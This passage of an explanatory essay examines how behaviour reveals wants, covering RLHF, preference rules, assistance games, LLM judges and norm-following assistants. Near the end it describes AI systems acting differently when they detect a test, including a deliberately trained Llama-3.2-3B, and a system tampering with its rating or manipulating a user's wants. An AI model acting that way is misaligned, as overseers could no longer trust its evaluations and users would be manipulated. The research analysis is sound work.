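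A more sophisticated version treats reward as *evidence* about what a person values. Suppose someone enjoys a new dish, then learns that it consists of ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, they decide that the disgust comes from a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouth, so it is weak evidence about whether they value the dish. Similarly, a wet pavement is usually a sign of rain, but a much weaker one if we know that the sprinklers were on. Ana could decide that she likes her bed at six because humans have a built-in liking for warmth, and that this is weak evidence about what she values.

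A critic of this view pointed out that we could just as well count a built-in liking as one of her values. If half of a television screen showing a computer-generated apple turned blue, we would probably say the television had gone wrong, but there is no real apple to check the picture against. Similarly, two people could have the same history of rewards and disagree about which rewards to explain away, and no further evidence would settle the disagreement.

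Defenders of the view accept this but reply that useful quantities are often slightly uncertain even when we know all the facts. In the standard statistical model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. That is a good answer if the remaining uncertainty is small. It is tiny for a gas because there are so many particles, but Ana's friends disagree about which of two things she would rather do.

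### People who think they want things

Unlike thermostats, people wonder what they want. They say things like "I thought I wanted that job, but I hated it", as though there were a fact about what they wanted and they had been wrong about it. The commenter who brought up Kasparov also argued that if we model people as complicated thermostats, we would never predict that one of them would write an essay about people being complicated thermostats. Anyone who builds a model of Ana to help her already wants something. Even Dennett's Martians have to think of themselves as having beliefs and desires if they make bets and predictions.

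This is a strong argument against leaving wants out altogether, but a weaker one for there being a single correct list of them. Steiner replied that he uses several models of himself, all of them vague and sometimes wrong, which agree in familiar situations and disagree in strange ones. He compared them to train lines that share a track for a while and then split. Someone who has only travelled the shared part can't work out which line they wanted by thinking harder about the journey so far.

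People could also be wrong to think there is a fact about what they want for them to discover. A program that was certain it lived in the Game of Life, but was really connected to a camera in somebody's flat, would keep revising its beliefs about which squares were on, even though none of those squares existed. People also sometimes describe a change in what they want rather than a discovery about it, as when someone says "I used to care about that, but I don't any more."

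Dennett noticed that language can make our wants look more exact than they are. Suppose you order some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. You didn't have a number in mind, but once you give one, you have a reason to want exactly that many. Something similar may happen when a friend asks Ana whether she *really* wants to run. Her answer is good evidence of what she will now try to do, but weaker evidence that she had a definite preference before her friend asked.

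### Would other learners find the same wants?

Some AI researchers think that many different learners would arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. They call such concepts *natural abstractions*, and the concept of a tree in Wentworth's argument is a plausible example. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* makes the related claim that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from what they sense. If wants are among the patterns in human behaviour, an AI system that observes enough people might find them without being told to look for them.

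However, the patterns worth finding depend partly on what the learner needs. In an example Dennett borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects has to track each one, so it needs the idea of a single insect, but an anteater only needs to know roughly where the ants are. Similarly, a system that has to predict how much electricity a city will use might never need the idea that one person wants something.

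This matters less for language models, which have probably learned our concept of wanting from what people write. But Ana's friends both have that concept and still disagree about what she wants, so an AI system could have it too and be no better at settling the question.

### Which parts could experiments settle?

Some of this dispute is empirical. Dennett separated two claims that people often confuse. The first is that human behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He thought the success of everyday predictions had put this beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain, with a separate state for each belief or desire, produces the pattern in behaviour. He thought there were good reasons to investigate this, but not to assume it.

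The philosopher Jerry Fodor was confident that the second claim was true. Paul Churchland, another philosopher, expected neuroscience to find a much better way to predict people, after which we would stop believing in beliefs and desires. Dennett doubted that a detailed account of the brain would replace the everyday one, since it might be more accurate but far too cumbersome to use. Finding a state in Ana's brain that affects everything connected with running would support Fodor's view. If researchers weakened that state, she would stop setting the alarm, looking at running shoes and asking about races, all at once. Fodor's view would look much less likely if each of these habits had a separate cause.

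Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, under which a pattern is real if a short program can translate the physical system into the interpretation. This could in principle favour one of Ana's friends. Suppose a short program could translate brain states into wants for thousands of people, and its result for Ana was "she wants to run", while a program that instead produced "she wants to sleep" needed a long list of special rules. Anyone who accepts the test would then have a good reason to prefer the first account.

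Researchers could also test the argument from Kasparov by comparing two predictors with the same computing power, only one of which represents people as wanting things, in situations new to both. To test for natural abstractions, they could train very different systems on human behaviour without any human words for wanting, then check whether the systems separate wants from lapses in the same places. A shared concept of an object such as a bed wouldn't be enough. To find out how common cases like Ella's are, several teams could model the same people from different starting points and see whether their disagreements shrink as they collect more data.

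These experiments could show that one description of Ana takes less computation to use, is closer to what happens in her brain, and is more common among other learners, but not that any of these properties makes something a want. Someone who thinks Ana's wants are whatever she would endorse after careful thought could accept every result and still say that the simplest description of her brain omits them.

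## What does this mean for AI systems meant to act on what people want?

Engineers who build a system to help Ana have to decide what to treat as her wants, whether or not there is a fact about what she wants. Much of the research leaves that decision unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, 87 per cent relied on maximising some kind of utility, and 91 per cent named no particular group of people whose values an AI system should follow.

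These percentages are rough, because two people reading the same paper agreed on whether it defined values only about 75 per cent of the time. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and came from a search for works citing four influential papers on training AI with human feedback, so it is no surprise that most of them use preferences. But we can also see what the main methods assume by looking at how each one infers what people want from what they do.

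### Picking the better answer

Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to score answers in a way that accounts for these picks, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Getting from picks to scores requires a choice rule, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule:

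P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)]).

Here r is the score. This is softmax choice with two options and a β of 1, so if four people in five prefer A, A's score is 1.39 higher, the same gap as on Ana's mornings. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation don't use a separate reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods still assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well.

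People can also compare short clips of behaviour, such as a robot moving across a room. Researchers have to decide what people are judging, and most assume it is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is a mistake. They imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it ends before the impact, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available when later consequences are counted.

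Suppose people watch two clips of Ana's evening that both end at bedtime. She sets her alarm in one and leaves it off in the other, and four in five viewers prefer the clip where she sets it. Under the summed-reward rule, setting the alarm must in itself be worth 1.39 more than leaving it off, much as in the ritual rewards. Under the regret rule, the difference of 1.39 includes the value of what follows, so the viewers may care only about the morning.

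Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret rule, enough of their comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The summed-reward rule gives no such guarantee, even for people who follow it exactly. For example, adding a constant to every reward never changes a comparison between two clips of equal length, but it can change what a robot should do. A robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal should get there as quickly as possible. If we add 2 points to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step and should avoid reaching the goal.

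As before, people who never make mistakes may reveal only the order in which they rank the outcomes. Suppose they can choose between a certain 0 points and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If they judge by outcomes, they will rank winning above 0 and 0 above losing whether the prize is 9 points or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

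To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 comparisons between clips. The regret rule predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward rule, but neither predicted them very well. The regret rule typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57 per cent (an average error of 0.57), compared with 54 per cent for summed reward (0.62) and 50 per cent for a coin toss (0.69). With about 90 comparisons or fewer, rewards learned with the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward rule. With about 180 or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. The team had gathered some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward rule, which produced worse driving than random moves without it.

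The regret rule is a better model of these people, but it also assumes that they can recognise good behaviour. In the game they could, up to a point, because the experimenters had told them what each outcome was worth in dollars. No one can tell Ana's viewers what a run is worth to her, so whether they see regret in a lie-in will depend on whether they think she wants to run or to sleep.

For a chatbot, the two rules agree when people compare complete answers to one request and nothing happens afterwards. They differ when an answer has consequences that its score leaves out, such as when it pleases the reader but sends the rest of the conversation in the wrong direction.

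### Machines that are unsure what we want

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Part of the appeal is that uncertainty about what the person wants gives the machine a reason to ask and to accept correction. Researchers have made such games much larger, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

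A machine can only be unsure about wants that its model of the person can represent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how the machine updates its beliefs about the person's goal depends on the person's entire policy as well as the action it sees, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each goal. If the machine assumes the wrong policy, it can become confident about the wrong goal.

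Suppose Ana prefers running by 1.61 and has a comfort bonus of 3, but the machine assumes softmax choice without any bonus. It starts with equal odds that she prefers running by 1.61 or sleeping by 1.39. After ten mornings, eight of them in bed, it gives odds of about 16,000 to one that she would rather sleep. It now has little reason to ask her, and if she objects, only very strong evidence would outweigh those mornings. Letting the machine consider more possible goals wouldn't help, because it is wrong about how she pursues her goals.

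The person may also have overlooked an option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper packet will conclude that they like paying more. In the most extreme case, the robot concludes that the best choice a person could have made was the worst one, and updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

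*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested machines meant to help simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. Machines that ignored this learning were worse than no help in almost every case. Machines that assumed the wrong kind of learning generally did better than those that ignored it, but sometimes they still failed to help.

A machine can partly remedy this by estimating how well its model fits. The robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) infers β along with the person's preferences. If someone's actions make no sense under any preference the robot can represent, the estimated β falls and the robot relies less on its interpretation. This should help when a person cares about something the designers forgot, but it wouldn't help with Ana, because "she wants to sleep"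 fits her mornings perfectly.

### Can we just ask a language model?

We can describe Ana's evenings and mornings to a large language model in ordinary words and ask what she wants, without giving it a planner or a list of possible rewards. It might well answer that she wants to be someone who runs, finds it hard at six in the morning, and could try going to bed earlier. That answer is more sensible than any reward function in this discussion, and close to what a thoughtful friend might tell her.

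This probably solves much of the practical problem, and most everyday requests don't require a deeper theory of wanting. A language model has learned from what people write about wanting, which, like labelled examples, gives it evidence beyond behaviour. It can also ask Ana questions, explain both of her friends' views, and offer to do something different tomorrow. If she tells it to book a cheap flight, it can probably guess that she doesn't want to change planes three times to save five euros.

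The model's answer is still a prediction of what people would say, which training has shifted towards answers that people or other models prefer. Asking "What does Ana want?" may get a different answer from "What would be good for Ana?" or "What would Ana say if she were rested?", so somebody has to choose which question to ask. The model's sources may also be one-sided, since people who write about morning runs often favour them.

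Checking the answers against people would help, but researchers increasingly use language models for the checking too. Smart and colleagues found studies that replaced human judges with models or simulated people, partly because humans are slow, expensive and unreliable. They call this trend "alignment without humans". A model's guess about Ana may then be checked only against another model's guess about her. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites research in which automated judges favoured their own answers, gave different verdicts depending on the order of the options, and struggled to mark tasks they couldn't solve themselves.

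A more serious problem arises when a system searches hard for plans that a language model will rate highly. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is excellent and gets the top rating, but the model also mistakenly gives that rating to one bad plan in 10,000. A system that considers ten plans will rarely encounter such a mistake. At the same error rate, a system that considers a million plans will find about 10 excellent ones and 100 bad ones with top ratings, so if it picks one of these at random, it will pick a bad one ten times out of eleven.

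The system might also interfere with whatever produces the rating. If it aims to receive the message "You did what Ana wanted", it could write the message itself or persuade Ana to want something easier. A language model can recognise that she meant neither, but this protects her only if it leads the system to reject such plans, and a system that knows what people mean may still have a different aim.

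Language models are also less reliable guides where people have said little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted in 2024 that even strong models struggled to reproduce human judgements on subtle moral questions. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence about current ones. They also worried that we can't check an answer against human opinion when the question is far outside human experience, such as what "healthy" should mean for a cyborg, and this concern has held up better. They suggest combining language models with formal systems for reasoning about norms and arguments, although they accept that people would ultimately have to judge those systems too.

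### Helping without deciding what people want

Some researchers hope to avoid the question. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that there was "no need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes. Developers can build useful systems in several ways without locating anyone's wants, but each gives up some of what value learning was meant to provide.

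The most familiar approach is to follow instructions. Unlike a perfect copy of Ana, a system that follows her instructions can do things she can't, and it doesn't need to know why she wants them done. But it can't correct her aims, so if she asks for the wrong thing, it will help her get it, unless it also has some view of what she really wants.

An AI system that follows instructions must still decide which ones count. Ana may say at ten in the evening, "Get me up at six, whatever I tell you then," and at six, "Leave me alone." Following the latest instruction means treating her as her sceptical friend does, while following the earlier one means agreeing with the other friend. Ana can choose a rule for such conflicts herself, which is better than having an engineer choose it for her, but she may choose a different rule in the evening than in the morning.

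Another approach is to learn preferences only for a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They describe most comparisons in RLHF as judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well an answer follows the instructions, rather than of how good something is for a person overall. A running app could therefore learn that Ana likes flat routes without estimating whether she should get up.

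This approach gives no guidance on how the different parts of a person's life fit together. Suppose Ana also has a sleep app, which has learned from her ratings that she likes undisturbed mornings. Each app may be right about its own task, but at six one will ring and the other will try to keep the room quiet. Developers could let one system use different scores in different contexts, but it would then need a rule to decide which context it was in. It might also raise its score by steering Ana into a context where scoring well is easier.

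Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a third approach for broad assistants, in which the system follows norms suited to its role. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate those norms. A hotel receptionist who makes wake-up calls works somewhat like this. The receptionist calls at the time the guest requested, and perhaps calls again, but doesn't force the guest out of bed. The receptionist can do the job well without deciding whether the guest truly wants to run.

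Norms can also cover cases that preferences leave open. People's preferences change as they learn, reflect, or get used to bad conditions, and a system that aims only to satisfy Ana's current preferences might try to shift them. A norm can forbid this without settling which of her past, present and future preferences is the real one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related criticism that current methods train a model on preferences captured at one moment, and the finished model keeps optimising for those preferences while its users change.

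An AI system that follows norms is no longer meant to do the best for each person. A good receptionist could make Ana's wake-up call for ten years while she slept through every run she wanted. The people who negotiate the norms may disagree, and the more powerful among them may get their way. If developers try to infer norms from people's judgements, they will again have to decide which judgements are mistakes. But people can write a norm down, argue about it in public and change it, which is much harder to do with a reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a finished method.

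### What does an AI system want?

Developers face a similar problem when they test whether an AI system has the goals they intended. They can run it thousands of times in conditions they control, which no one can do with Ana, but they still have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes an easier case than usual, in which the observer can see the utility that the system is maximising, and the system always picks the option it expects to produce the most utility. The system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are also correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The wants and the planner are therefore both known, and the observer is unsure only about the system's underlying model of how the world works.

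In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60. The system then moves to patients who all take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the original patients had. Two accounts of the disease fit the training data exactly. In one, A now works for 20 per cent of patients and B for 80. In the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40. Even a perfectly rational system could have learned either account, so its training record doesn't show which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

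The paper proves exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out A only if two shares of the original patients add up to more than 1: those who had the new blood pressure and got better on B, and those who had it and didn't get better on A. The shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the observer can't rule out A. Only 40 per cent of the patients had that blood pressure, so the sum could never have exceeded 0.8. With two treatments and no other information about the patients, the observer can't rule out either treatment unless more than half of the training cases resemble the new situation.

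Watching the system in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule any of them out. Behaviour gives some information about how much harm the system expects to cause, but it never shows whether the system intends to be fair, in the sense of expecting that a patient would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group.

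All these results assume that the observer can see what the system is maximising. Developers who worry that a system has picked up a substitute goal in training can't see this. If the substitute could be anything, behaviour puts no limit on what the system will prefer elsewhere. If developers know that the substitute goal is met in at least 90 per cent of cases with a good measured outcome, behaviour does set some limits, but they are looser than the original ones. In the medical example, even the original limits were too loose to exclude either treatment.

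AI systems may fit the standard assumptions better than people do. Smart and colleagues quote Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who report that language models' values conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as the models become more capable. Smart and colleagues ask whether this is surprising, given how developers train the models. Consistent choices would make a utility function easier to fit, but the function would describe the system only under the conditions tested.

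Santos-Grueiro argues that this gap matters especially for systems that can pick up clues that they are being tested. Suppose Ana always gets up at six to run when a friend is staying. An observer who visits only as her guest will record that she runs every morning, and more visits won't correct the record. Similarly, an AI system might behave well in every test and differently elsewhere, either because it has a different goal or because it has come to depend on some feature of the tests.

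Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite set of interactions, that systems may respond to clues that they are being tested, and that two possible systems behave identically in the tests but differently outside them. Under these assumptions, no such test can tell the two apart. The proof is short and rests almost entirely on the last assumption. He claims only that passing the tests doesn't establish what a system would do everywhere. He doesn't claim that the result holds universally or that tests are useless, since they can find failures and show how a system behaves within the range they cover.

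To show that such systems can exist, he trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply with its instructions when a prompt made clear that it was a test. The model behaved differently when a prompt only implied this. He deliberately trained it to do this, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the pattern, but not how often it arises by accident.

He also derives a limit that testers could use. The difference between a system's average behaviour in tests and in real use can't exceed √(2I), where I measures how much the available clues reveal about whether the system is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, I is about 0.69 when the clues fully reveal which it is and 0 when they reveal nothing. When I is 0.02, the probability of any given action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Making tests look more like real use therefore limits how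 far a system's behaviour can change between them. But a system that did something disastrous once in 10,000 real uses, and never in a test, would stay well within that limit.
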